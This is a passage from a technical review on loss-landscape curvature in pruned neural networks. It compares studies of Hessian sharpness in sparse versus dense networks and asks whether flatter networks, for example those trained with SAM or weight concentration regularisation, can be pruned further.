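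Evci and colleagues also computed the full Hessian of LeNet5, restricted to the kept weights. The positive part of the spectrum had a similar shape in the sparse and dense networks during training. This seems to conflict with the threefold rise in C that Lee and colleagues found, but the studies used different networks and masks, and spectra with similar overall shapes can have different largest eigenvalues.

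The clearer difference was that the dense network had more negative eigenvalues. Negative curvature can help gradient descent because the loss falls increasingly fast as the weights move along a direction of negative curvature. A sparse network with fewer of these directions could therefore train slowly. Neither λmax nor the condition number of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, would measure this effect. RigL's changes to the mask created new, large negative eigenvalues. Evci and colleagues leave open whether the gradient points along the corresponding directions, as it would have to for training to speed up.

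More recent work uses curvature to choose the mask. Navarrete, Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues (2025), in *What Scalable Second-Order Information Knows for Pruning at Initialization*, first trained a small network on two classes of digits and compared the movement of its weights with the Hessian at initialisation. The weights moved furthest along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues were largest in magnitude, and this was visible after the first step. Curvature at a random starting point therefore contains some information about training, at least in a network this small.

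Navarrete and colleagues then scored each weight w by

|wg + ½w²h|,

where g is the gradient for that weight and h is its diagonal entry in the Hessian, estimated with random vectors as in Hutchinson's method. The formula keeps the first-order term that Optimal Brain Damage drops, since the gradient at initialisation is far from zero. Updating the batch-normalisation statistics before scoring also made it less likely that pruning would wipe out an entire layer. On several image classifiers, the resulting masks matched or beat those of other methods that prune at initialisation. The score estimates how much the loss would change if a weight disappeared, however, and a mask can do well by that standard and still leave a badly conditioned network.

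## Curvature at the end of retraining

In the largest set of measurements on trained networks, sparse networks finished in flatter regions of the loss than dense networks did. One might expect the opposite, because sparse networks often train slowly on a loss whose gradient changes quickly. The result is hard to interpret because many of the sparse networks had probably not finished learning.

### Lower final sharpness in ResNet-50

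In *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization*, Kuznedelev, Kurtic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three methods that prune during training. Gradual magnitude pruning removes more of the smallest weights every few epochs and never restores them. RigL holds the sparsity fixed and changes which connections are active. AC/DC alternates between phases that train every weight and phases that train only the largest ones. Each method ends by training under a fixed mask, so its final network is comparable to one at the end of retraining.

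The experiments covered several high sparsities and runs of 100 to 1,000 epochs. Each run ended with an estimate of λmax from 20 steps of power iteration, counting only the non-zero weights. AC/DC, RigL and gradual magnitude pruning all produced sparse networks with a lower final λmax than the dense network. The final λmax decreased with sparsity and increased with the length of the run. AC/DC and RigL gave slightly flatter networks than gradual magnitude pruning.

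Every run followed the same learning-rate schedule, which peaked at 0.5 in the second epoch and then fell linearly to zero, so different learning rates can't explain the effect of sparsity. The schedule could explain part of the effect of run length, though. As the learning rate η approaches zero, the limit 2/η grows without bound, so λmax can rise. A 100-epoch run spends about one epoch with η below 0.005, while a 1,000-epoch run spends about ten, so λmax has ten times as many steps in which to rise.

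λmax may fall with sparsity partly because the Hessian covers fewer weights. At 95% sparsity it covers about a twentieth of them, and deleting a weight's row and column can lower λmax but never raise it. One could measure this effect by restricting the trained dense network's Hessian to the weights that the sparse mask keeps, while leaving the other weights at their trained values. Kuznedelev and colleagues don't report such a control.

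Bair and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50 with SGD, also found a much lower λmax at the end of fine-tuning than before pruning. They seem to have taken the first measurement after a warm-up of about 10 epochs, when the learning rate was near its peak of 1.024, and the second after 90 epochs, when it was near zero. That decrease in the learning rate would normally let λmax rise, so it can't account for the lower λmax.

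### Evidence of unfinished training

Kuznedelev and colleagues also found that sparse networks need much longer training than dense ones. In separate AC/DC runs on ImageNet, they varied the number of epochs and recorded which number gave the best validation accuracy.

| Sparsity | Best run length |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88 epochs |
| 80% and 90% | 250 epochs |
| 95% and 98% | At least 500 epochs, the longest they tried |

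The training loss follows the same pattern. After 100 epochs, the 95% sparse network had about the same training loss and prediction uncertainty as a dense network after 24. Even after 250 epochs, an 80% sparse network had a slightly higher loss than a dense one after 100.

Limited capacity could also cause a high loss, but a second experiment makes it less likely to be the main cause. The experiment used ResNet-18 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels. The dense network did best after 25 epochs, and the 95% and 99% sparse networks after 150. At almost every sparsity, the best network had a training loss of about 0.17, so the sparse networks could generally fit the data as well as the dense one when trained for longer.

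Since λmax usually rises during training, a low value may only mean that training has further to go. Comparing both ResNet-50s after 100 epochs could mean comparing a dense network whose λmax is near its peak with a sparse one whose λmax has completed about a quarter of its rise. Kuznedelev and colleagues note that even their longest sparse runs were too short for λmax to level off.

Training progress alone can't explain the differences in λmax. If it did, AC/DC would have produced sharper networks than gradual magnitude pruning, because it reached a lower training loss, but its λmax was slightly lower.

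The sparse networks' low λmax is more surprising because their predictions are uncertain. Cross-entropy curves more at lower confidence, so an uncertain network should have a sharper loss, other things being equal. If most of λmax comes from the Gauss-Newton matrix, the sparse networks' outputs must respond less strongly to changes in their weights. This could be a permanent effect of having fewer weights, or the response could still be growing when training stops.

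### Hessian diagonals under two kinds of mask

McDermott and Parhi compared different masks as well as different sparsities. Their full table of Hessian diagonals for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 also includes standard deviations and results for a 60% sparse mask from iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) on distilled data.

| Network | Mean ± standard deviation | Smallest entry | Largest entry |
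|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.0048 ± 0.0350 | −1.85 | 1.34 |
| IMP, 60% sparsity | 0.0051 ± 0.0559 | −3.07 | 4.51 |
| IMP, 90% sparsity | 0.0035 ± 0.0594 | −6.32 | 6.13 |
| IMP on distilled data, 60% sparsity | 0.0047 ± 0.0286 | −0.98 | 2.09 |
| IMP on distilled data, 90% sparsity | 0.0037 ± 0.0354 | −2.34 | 1.73 |

The paper does not specify whether the means cover only the kept weights or also count each removed weight as zero. In an earlier paper with the same numbers, McDermott and Cummings suggest that the smoother values at high sparsity may come from the lower dimension of the landscape. That explanation makes most sense if the removed weights count as zeros, since an average over the kept weights doesn't automatically shrink when there are fewer of them. A program that applies the mask by multiplication would also produce these zeros by default. Neither clue is conclusive, so the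 next table gives the trace relative to the dense network under both readings.

| Mask | Total, kept weights only | Per kept weight, kept weights only | Total, zeros counted | Per kept weight, zeros counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMP, 60% | 0.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 2.7 |
| Distilled data, 60% | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.4 |
| IMP, 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| Distilled data, 90% | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 7.7 |

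At 90% sparsity, the total trace is lower than the dense network's on either reading, but at 60% sparsity with ordinary IMP, whether it is higher or lower depends on the reading.

The extremes don't have this problem, because adding zeros to the list can't change its largest or smallest entry. With ordinary IMP, the largest diagonal entry, which is the highest curvature along any single weight, rose from 1.34 to 6.13 at 90% sparsity even though the trace fell. This doesn't prove that λmax rose, because λmax is at least as large as that entry but can be much larger. The distilled-data masks gave standard deviations a little over half as large as those from ordinary IMP.

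According to the 2023 paper, these numbers come from one batch of data, so the extremes may be unrepresentative. Neither paper clearly states that the weights were fully trained. At 90% sparsity with ordinary IMP, the most negative entry is slightly larger in magnitude than the most positive one, which would be unusual near a minimum.

### Whether two runs reach the same basin

McDermott and Parhi also applied the interpolation test of Frankle and colleagues to masked networks. They measured the training loss, instead of the error, along the straight line between two runs with different data orders. If the loss doesn't rise, the two runs have ended in the same basin. A rise is called a loss barrier, though a curved path between the runs might still avoid it.

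As with the small network on CIFAR-10, ResNet-10 on the ten-class ImageNet-10 showed no barrier with the distilled-data masks, but it did show one with ordinary IMP masks and when dense. The two kinds of mask removed very similar fractions of each layer, but the positions of the removed weights were almost unrelated. Which weights remain therefore matters a great deal, even when the number in each layer hardly changes. Saleem and colleagues likewise found larger top eigenvalues in VGG-16 after random pruning than after magnitude pruning.

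The networks that shared a basin also had higher training losses. McDermott and Parhi suggest that ordinary IMP keeps weights that learn unusual examples, and that these weights make the loss both sharper and easier to reduce. They don't test this explanation directly, but the result is another case in which a flatter loss goes with a poorer fit.

The height of the loss barrier between two minima is not a measure of λmax at either one. For example, the one-weight loss c(x² − a²)² has minima at a and −a, with curvature 8ca² at each and a barrier of height ca⁴ between them. Changing a from 1 to 4 and c from 1 to 1/64 lowers the curvature from 8 to 2 but raises the barrier from 1 to 4, because the minima are further apart.

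Kuznedelev and colleagues saved a 95% sparse AC/DC network every 100 epochs during a single 1,000-epoch run, then interpolated between consecutive checkpoints. They found a barrier between each checkpoint and the next. The barriers grew during training, which they attribute to progressive sharpening. But AC/DC also changes its mask between checkpoints. A network halfway between two checkpoints has every weight that is non-zero in either one, so some of the barrier may come from mixing two masks.

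### Sharpness during lottery-ticket retraining

A measurement at the end of training can also give a different ranking from one near the start. Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Spending Your Winning Lottery Better After Drawing It*, tracked λmax at every epoch while retraining a ResNet-18 with 91% sparsity on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They compared the standard recipe with one that made four changes:

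- smoother activation functions in place of ReLU
- additional skip connections
- rescaled initial weights in each layer
- softened labels, which give a little probability to the wrong classes

The modified recipe began with a higher λmax than the standard one, but its λmax fell quickly and ended lower. Which recipe appears sharper therefore depends on whether λmax is measured in the first few epochs or at the end of retraining. The modified recipe's test accuracy was 3.11 percentage points higher.

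The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 90 and 135, so the simple stability limit 2/η rose from 20 to 200 and then to 2,000. Momentum and small batches change the exact limits, but measurements from before and after a drop are still not comparable. Both recipes followed the same schedule, so comparing them at the same epoch is fair.

Jaiswal and colleagues averaged λmax over three batches per epoch. Their curves show that two networks with the same sparsity can have quite different curvature. The comparison included no dense network, so we can't tell from it whether pruning itself made the loss sharper or flatter.

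It's also hard to tell how much the lower curvature contributed to the accuracy, because the four changes affect more than curvature. Extra skip connections lowered the dense network's accuracy by 0.77 points but raised the sparse network's by 1.05 at 91% sparsity and 2.22 at 97%. The evidence for smoother activations is less consistent. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that sparse networks suffer because ReLU sets so many signals to zero, but in their measurements the share of zeros in the last group of layers fell from 65.5% at 20% sparsity to 53.2% at 97%.

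### Results in the other direction

Sakamoto and Sato (2022), in *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective*, found that curvature at the end of retraining rose with sparsity. They ran IMP with a low learning rate, rewound the weights to their initial values and retrained with SGD. Each Hessian trace is an average over three sparse networks.

| Network and data | Trace at 90% sparsity | Trace at 95% sparsity |
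|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1,556 | 1,786 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 4,010 | 6,340 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 107 | 171 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 231 | 411 |

The trace rose between 90% and 95% sparsity in all four cases, although half as many weights remained. If the trace covers only the kept weights, as their loss plots do, the trace per kept weight more than doubled each time. The table has no row for the dense network, so the trace may have fallen a lot between 0% and 90%. That would resemble the eigenvalues Saleem and colleagues measured in ResNet-20, which fell over the first rounds of IMP and rose in the later ones.

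The choice of optimiser can reverse how the trace changes with sparsity. Sakamoto and Sato repeated the measurements with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. SAM lowered the trace in every case. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, the trace with SAM also fell as sparsity increased, from 2,071 to 758.

They also compared learning rates at a fixed sparsity. A higher rate led to a flatter minimum along the top eigenvector, but the flatter network again had a higher training loss, and its test accuracy was lower. SAM was an exception to the pattern in accuracy. At the same low learning rate, it gave flatter networks than SGD did, and they had higher test accuracy.

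*Sparse Double Descent* (2022) uses another definition of flatness. It restores the removed weights, retrains the whole network, and examines the loss around the result. For ResNet-18, sparser starting networks tended to lead to sharper minima. This result describes a dense network that began from a sparse one, so it doesn't contradict measurements on the sparse network itself. Sakamoto and Sato prefer to add noise only to the kept weights, because the removed weights may not be at a minimum in the full space.

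In *ZO-SAM*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted the loss around a dense network and around networks with 90% and 95% sparsity. The loss formed a smooth, wide basin around the dense network and was steeper and narrower around the sparse ones. Gradients also varied more at 95% sparsity than at 90%. The plots don't give eigenvalues, and how steep they look depends strongly on the directions and scale used.

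### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result. Dashes mark the two that compare loss plots.

| Study | Pruning | Point of measurement | Quantity | Same learning rate? | Same training loss? | Change with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuznedelev and colleagues | During training, three methods | End of training | λmax | Yes | No | Falls |
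| Bair and colleagues | Whole channels | End of fine-tuning | λmax | No | No | Lower than before pruning |
| Saleem and colleagues | IMP with rewinding | End of each round | 100 largest eigenvalues | Yes | No | Falls, then rises |
| McDermott and Parhi | IMP on real or distilled data | Unclear | Hessian diagonal | Unclear | No | Total trace lower at 90%; larger extremes with ordinary IMP |
| Sakamoto and Sato | IMP from initial weights | End of retraining | Trace | Yes | No | Rises from 90% to 95% with SGD |
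| Jaiswal and colleagues | IMP, 91% sparsity | Every epoch | λmax | Yes | No | One sparsity only |
| *Sparse Double Descent* | Pruning, then restoring all weights | After dense retraining | Loss plot | – | – | Sharper |
| Ji and colleagues | Sparse training | – | Loss plot | – | – | Steeper |
| Lee and colleagues | At initialisation | Average over training | Rate of change of the gradient | Unclear | No | Rises |
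| Zhao and colleagues | At initialisation | Throughout training | Pseudo-condition number | Yes | No | Rises |

Some of the conflict may come from measuring different quantities. A plot's steepness along a typical random direction of fixed length depends on the trace per kept weight, which can rise even when λmax and the total trace both fall, so Ji and Kuznedelev could both be right. The pseudo-condition number can also rise while λmax falls, as in the running example without w₃.

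The stage of training could explain other differences. With cross-entropy, λmax often rises at first and then falls as the network's predictions become more confident. Suppose pruning only halves the speed of this process. On an easy problem, λmax may be past its peak in the dense network by epoch 100 but just reaching it in the sparse one, so the sparse network looks sharper. On a hard problem, λmax may still be rising in both networks, and the sparse one looks flatter because it is further behind.

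Small networks on CIFAR-10 may be closer to the easy case, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet to the hard one. Kuznedelev and colleagues also used softened labels in their sharpness runs, which penalize very confident predictions and could delay or prevent the late fall in curvature. This account would fit both the rising traces that Sakamoto and Sato reported and the falling λmax in ResNet-50. It doesn't fit the comparison between AC/DC and gradual magnitude pruning, so a delay is probably only part of the explanation.

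A delay is also unlikely to explain the threefold rise that Lee and colleagues found, since they averaged over the whole of training. They pruned only once, at initialisation, whereas RigL and AC/DC can correct a bad choice of connections. Lower learning rates for their sparse networks may also have contributed to the rise. A sparse network could have a rougher loss during training and a lower λmax at the end, but nobody has shown both in the same network.

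### An experiment to separate the explanations

A first test that needs little compute would compare λmax in the dense ResNet-50 after 24 epochs and the 95% sparse one after 100, both of which Kuznedelev and colleagues have already trained. Their training losses are similar, and both runs ended with a learning rate of zero. If their λmax values were also similar, unfinished training would be the likely reason for the gap at equal run lengths. If the sparse network were still much flatter, sparsity itself would be a better explanation. However, the dense run would have had less time at low learning rates, so a small difference would be hard to interpret.

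A more decisive experiment would train dense and sparse versions of one network from the same initial weights, with fixed masks and the same constant learning rate. It would record the masked λmax, the total trace and the trace per kept weight at several chosen training losses. Plotting curvature against training loss instead of epochs would remove differences that arise only because one network trains more slowly. Restricting the dense network's Hessian to the kept weights would show how much of any remaining difference came from leaving the pruned weights out of the Hessian.

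The runs would need repeating at several learning rates, including one low enough that the stability limit doesn't hold both networks at the same λmax. They would also need several random seeds and at least two kinds of mask, given how much the distilled-data masks changed the results.

Starting with fine-tuned language models might take less compute than starting with ImageNet. When Kuznedelev and colleagues extended the fine-tuning of a 90% sparse BERT, a small language model, its training loss could fall to zero within a few epochs while its validation accuracy dropped. Dense and sparse versions could therefore reach the same training loss without hundreds of epochs. But sparse language models often need much higher learning rates than dense ones to train well, so comparing the two at a single shared rate could put one at a disadvantage.

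## Whether flatter networks can be pruned further

If the loss is flat around a trained network, removing weights should increase the loss less, so it should be possible to prune more of them. But the increase also depends on how far and in which direction pruning moves the weights, and training methods that lower curvature usually change both.

### The claim in its simplest form

At a minimum, the second-order estimate of the damage from a pruning step δ is ½δᵀHδ. If R is the length of the step, so that R² is the sum of the squares of the removed weights, this estimate is at most ½λmaxR². If we accept a rise of ε, a cut is safe whenever

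R² ≤ 2ε/λmax.

Halving λmax doubles the R² that this guarantee allows, but the guarantee is very weak. For a network with 10 million weights, all of size 0.01, a λmax of 100, a trace of 10,000 and an ε of 0.05, it covers the removal of only 10 weights. If the pruning step points in a typical random direction, the curvature along it is the average eigenvalue, 0.001, and the network can lose about a million weights. The trace is usually the better guide, unless the step lies along the top eigenvector.

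A network can also be flatter just because its weights are larger, which does not make it easier to prune. Suppose a model predicts wx and the target is 1. With x = 1, the best weight is 1 and the curvature is 1. With x = 0.5, the best weight is 2 and the curvature is only 0.25. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.5 in both cases, because the flatter model's larger weight offsets its lower curvature. The same can happen in real networks with batch normalisation. Doubling the weights of a normalised layer leaves its output essentially unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by four.

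### A limit based on the spectrum

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network*, derived a limit on how few weights a network can keep if its loss may rise by at most ε. The argument is geometric:

1. Near a minimum, the weight vectors whose loss is within ε of the original form an ellipsoid. Its radius along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is √(2ε/λ), so it is long in flat directions and short in steep ones.
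2. A mask defines a subspace, which contains every network whose removed weights are zero.
3. Pruning can succeed only if this subspace meets the ellipsoid. For a randomly oriented subspace in many dimensions, the chance of a meeting jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as the number of kept weights passes a threshold.

Written as a fraction q of all the weights, the threshold is the average, over all eigenvalues, of

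λR² / (λR² + 2ε).

A steep direction contributes almost 1 to this average and a flat one almost 0, so q is roughly the share of directions that are steep. This makes sense because the remaining weights can adjust to compensate for the removed ones, and each can compensate along about one steep direction. In the running example, as ε shrinks to zero, the eigenvalues 3 and 1 each contribute 1 and the eigenvalue 0 contributes nothing, which gives q = 2/3. From the minimum at (0.6, 0.8, 0.7), we can remove w₃ without increasing the loss if the other two weights adjust, but no single weight can fit both targets.

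The trace enters through an inequality. If t is the trace divided by the number of weights, then

q ≤ tR² / (tR² + 2ε).

A lower trace lowers this upper bound on q, which is the formal version of the claim that flatter networks allow more sparsity. But q can be far below the bound. The next table compares two networks with a million weights each, using R² = 100 and ε = 0.05.

| Spectrum | λmax | Trace | Ceiling on q | q |
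|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million eigenvalues of 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 eigenvalues of 10, the rest zero | 10 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.01% |

The second network has a λmax 10,000 times as large, yet it can lose almost all of its weights. In this theory, the number of flat directions matters most, and neither λmax nor the trace measures it.

### How well the limit matched experiments

The theory assumes that the gradient is zero, that the loss is quadratic all the way to the pruned weights, and that the mask's subspace is oriented at random. Real Hessians also have negative eigenvalues, which Zhang and colleagues replace with their absolute values. They set ε to the standard deviation of the training loss across batches.

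The formula depends heavily on near-zero eigenvalues, which Lanczos tends to miss. To estimate how many are missing, Zhang and colleagues sorted the weights by size into 100 groups and examined the Hessian row of the smallest weight in each. They treated a row of almost all zeros as a sign of a flat direction.

They then trained eight networks with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. They pruned each network once by magnitude and compared the smallest fraction of weights that still worked with the prediction.

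| Network and data | Predicted minimum kept | Actual minimum kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5-layer feed-forward, CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 12-layer feed-forward, CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 2.6% | 2.9% |

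The predictions are close in absolute terms, but the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 needed about a third more weights than predicted. The agreement supports the formula based on the full spectrum but does not test the trace inequality, which could hold without predicting much.

It is also weak evidence about flatness, because the ℓ1 penalty pushes most weights almost to zero. R² then stays tiny until pruning reaches the few large weights, where it rises steeply, so the predicted limit will fall near that point for a wide range of spectra. A better test of curvature's role would compare networks with similar weight sizes but different Hessians. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their upper and lower limits on the fraction of weights kept no longer coincide when the removed weights are not small.

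Wang, Guralnik and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Model Pruning*, turn the trace inequality round to bound the damage from a particular cut. Their method divides each weight's absolute value by the total, sums the squares of the results, and keeps as many weights as the inverse of that sum, rounded down. If it keeps a fraction p of N weights, they conclude that the loss changes by at most

(1 − p) × trace × R² / (2pN).

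This does not follow, because the original inequality limits the smallest fraction that could work, not the fraction someone chooses to keep. In the running example, at (0.6, 0.8, 0.7), the method keeps two weights and removes w₁. The loss then rises by 0.36, which exceeds the bound of 0.12. The rule for choosing the sparsity can still work well without the bound. On four CIFAR-10 networks, it removed between 43% and 62% of the weights, and the test loss fell slightly.

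### How much each round can remove

Paul, Chen and colleagues applied the same threshold formula to iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022), a year before Zhang and colleagues' paper, to find out why IMP has to remove weights a little at a time. At the end of each round, they estimated the whole Hessian spectrum with Lanczos and calculated the largest fraction of weights the next cut could remove for any given distance R. They then made cuts of many sizes, some at random and some by magnitude, and retrained. A cut succeeded if the retrained network matched the dense network's test error to within the normal variation between runs.

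Random pruning switched from success to failure at about the predicted fraction. The limit also fell from round to round as the loss landscape became sharper. This is good evidence that the spectrum constrains pruning, since the prediction used no information about how the retrained networks would perform. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the predictions sometimes miss the actual limit by a wide margin, which they attribute to errors in the estimated spectrum.

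Some magnitude pruning cuts succeeded slightly above the limit the theory predicts. The direction of the pruning step can explain this, but the small size of the removed weights can't, because the prediction already takes R into account. The theory assumes a random direction, but when Paul and colleagues plotted the error around trained networks, it rose more slowly along the step that removes the smallest 20% of weights than along one that removes a random 20%.

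Paul and colleagues leave open why small weights tend to lie in flat directions. Weight decay may be part of the reason. If the loss along one weight is ½h(w − a)² and weight decay adds ½γw², the best value of the weight is

w = ah / (h + γ).

With a weight decay coefficient of γ = 0.0005, a weight with curvature 0.1 keeps 99.5% of its original value a, but one with curvature 0.0001 keeps only 17%. Weight decay therefore shrinks low-curvature weights the most, and magnitude pruning removes them first.

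Their work also shows that weight size matters. Both kinds of rewinding produced new small weights in each round, which the next cut could remove. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate produced fewer small weights, so each further cut moved the network far in weight space and IMP failed at lower sparsities. Adjusting the cut each round to keep the pruned network in the low-error region saved a lot of training. On CIFAR-100, this reached the same sparsity in 7 rounds as fixed 20% cuts did in 11.

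### Training for flatness

A more direct test is to change the curvature and see whether pruning improves. The usual tool is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights w that minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of w. Finding that highest loss exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps:

1. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + e, where e = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.
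2. Compute the gradient there and apply it to the original weights, changing w to w − η∇L(w + e).

SAM takes two gradient calculations per step instead of one. The earlier two-weight loss ½sx², where s is the curvature along x, shows why it favours flat regions. At s = 3 and x = 0.01, ordinary gradient descent hardly changes s, because the slope along s is ½x² = 0.00005. With ρ = 0.1, SAM computes the gradient at x ≈ 0.11, where the slope along s is about 0.006, so it lowers the curvature about 120 times as fast.

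Yun, Jo and Lee (2025), in *Weight Concentration Regularization for Improving Pruning Robustness Under High Sparsity*, pruned networks by magnitude in one step, without retraining. At 92% sparsity, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.8% to 31.6% with SGD and from 95.2% to 87.2% with SAM. But SAM made almost no difference to a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, whose accuracy at the same sparsity dropped to 2.9% with SGD and 4.3% with SAM.

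SAM also changed the weights. In the ResNet-18, their variance was 0.00005 with SAM and 0.0019 with SGD. SAM therefore changes more than curvature, so its success can't be credited to flatness alone. The difference in variance doesn't show that networks trained with SAM prune better because their weights are smaller, since batch normalisation makes the overall scale largely irrelevant.

### Concentrating the weights

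The method that Yun and colleagues propose, weight concentration regularisation (WCR), does not target curvature at all. It adds a penalty to the training loss that depends only on the weights. For each layer, the penalty is

1 / (variance of the absolute weights + 10⁻⁸),

and training minimises the sum over layers, multiplied by a small coefficient. Four weights of size 1 have a variance of 0. The weights 2, 0, 0 and 0 have the same sum of squares but a variance of 0.75, so the penalty prefers them. It encourages a few large weights and many near zero, which suits magnitude pruning.

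The accuracy of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, changed as follows.

| Sparsity | SGD | SGD with WCR | SAM | SAM with WCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.75% | 92.63% | 95.19% | 94.08% |
| 92% | 31.60% | 80.24% | 87.20% | 93.91% |
| 94% | 26.10% | 59.91% | 76.29% | 93.77% |
| 96% | 19.69% | 25.70% | 48.36% | 92.08% |
| 97% | 19.22% | 20.30% | 36.87% | 87.33% |
| 98% | 15.32% | 16.31% | 21.54% | 54.56% |

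The gains were larger for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100. Adding WCR to SAM raised the network's accuracy from 4.3% to 78.0% at 92% sparsity, from 1.9% to 74.0% at 94%, and from 1.0% to 56.6% at 96%.

Yun and colleagues also tracked λmax in the unpruned ResNet-18, and WCR lowered it with both SGD and SAM. This fits the idea that flatter networks prune better, but larger weights could also explain the drop in λmax. WCR's penalty falls if all the weights grow, even if they become no more concentrated. In the pruning runs, WCR raised the variance of the weights from 0.0019 to 0.0035 with SGD and from 0.00005 to 0.00024 with SAM. If this were uniform growth in normalised layers, the curvature along those weights would fall by about half with SGD and four fifths with SAM, and the network would still compute the same function. The λmax measurements come from separate, longer runs with larger batches,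 so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to larger weights.

Uniform growth does not make a network easier to prune, so it can't explain the gains in accuracy. More variance also did not always help. With SGD, raising the penalty's coefficient a hundredfold increased the variance to 0.0226 but lowered accuracy at 92% sparsity from 80.2% to 47.4%.

Comparing only the pruned accuracies of language models can be misleading. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on questions that require common sense. At 30% sparsity, its average accuracy was 69.5% with WCR and 66.5% without it. But WCR had also raised the unpruned accuracy from 72.6% to 77.0%, so the model trained with WCR lost more to pruning (7.5 points instead of 6.1). The results for LLaMA-3.2-1B support the method better. With WCR, its accuracy was lower before pruning (64.6% instead of 67.4%) but higher at 30% sparsity (47.6%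 instead of 43.1%).

### Flatness in the scores that choose the mask

S2AP, the method of Piras and colleagues, holds the trained weights fixed and applies SAM's two-step update to their importance scores. The mask keeps the weights with the highest scores. The update uses the loss on adversarial examples and limits the shift in each layer's scores to a small fraction of their size.

Curvature with respect to the scores needs some interpretation. A small change to the scores usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps when two weights swap places. To get a useful gradient, the method treats the derivative of each mask entry with respect to its score as 1. If automatic differentiation makes the same substitution for second derivatives, the entry in row i and column j of the score Hessian is

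wᵢHᵢⱼwⱼ.

The entries of the score-space Hessian are the terms in the second-order estimate of pruning damage. Unlike the ordinary λmax, they do not change when the weights grow and the curvature shrinks to match. The score-space λmax may therefore be a better measure of sensitivity to pruning.

S2AP lowered this λmax in all but a few cases. Accuracy is best compared before fine-tuning, because S2AP also minimises sharpness during fine-tuning, this time in the weights. Piras and colleagues added S2AP to two existing methods, HARP and HYDRA, and also tried shifting the weights instead of the scores while searching for the mask. The table gives accuracy under adversarial attack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

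| Method and sparsity | Original | Shifting the weights | Shifting the scores (S2AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, 80% | 48.88% | 47.32% | 49.55% |
| HARP, 90% | 49.42% | 47.80% | 49.60% |
| HARP, 95% | 49.04% | 46.91% | 48.43% |
| HARP, 99% | 40.99% | 40.35% | 41.86% |
| HYDRA, 80% | 48.56% | 46.12% | 48.98% |
| HYDRA, 90% | 47.41% | 45.19% | 48.06% |
| HYDRA, 95% | 45.55% | 42.77% | 45.61% |
| HYDRA, 99% | 35.15% | 34.34% | 36.74% |

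S2AP's gains are mostly under one percentage point, and many are no larger than the variation between runs. At 99% sparsity, it improves VGG-16 far more, from 24.2% to 36.4% with HARP and from 20.5% to 29.7% with HYDRA.

Choosing the mask by shifting the weights gave lower accuracy than the original method in all eight rows. This is some evidence against the simple claim that flatter networks can be pruned further, since this version looks for masks whose loss is flat with respect to the weights. It doesn't refute the claim, because the trained weights were the same throughout and λmax in the weights was not measured.

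Lower sharpness and higher accuracy also didn't always go together under S2AP. Piras and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss when the scores shift by up to a set amount. For VGG-16 with HARP at 90% sparsity, S2AP slightly increased this rise at every shift size, yet accuracy before fine-tuning went up from 41.7% to 42.1%. For ResNet-18 with HARP at 95%, S2AP reduced the rise but also lowered accuracy. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion.

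Piras and colleagues suggest that S2AP works by making the choice of mask more stable. In ResNet-18 and WideResNet, the mask generally changed less during the search with S2AP than without it. In VGG-16, the original methods often had more stable masks, particularly at lower sparsities, but S2AP still improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% and 90% sparsity.

### Scaling the SAM radius with sparsity

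Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, minimise sharpness with respect to the kept weights while pruning gradually removes the others. They use a version of SAM that shifts large weights further than small ones. Their change is to increase the radius ρ as the sparsity s rises:

ρ(s) = ρ(0) / √(1 − s).

The radius grows 2.2-fold at 80% sparsity and 3.2-fold at 90% to keep the average absolute shift per weight constant when removed weights count as zeros. Without this scaling, the average would fall in proportion to √(1 − s) at sparsity s, because a step of fixed length has a smaller total absolute size when spread over fewer weights.

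The result depends on counting the removed weights. With a fixed radius, the typical shift per kept weight already grows as the network shrinks, by about 3.2 times at 90% sparsity, and the new rule raises this to 10 times. A sparse network trained this way therefore has to tolerate much larger changes to each weight than the dense one did. That may well be useful, but it makes the flatness requirement stricter instead of only adjusting it for the network's smaller size.

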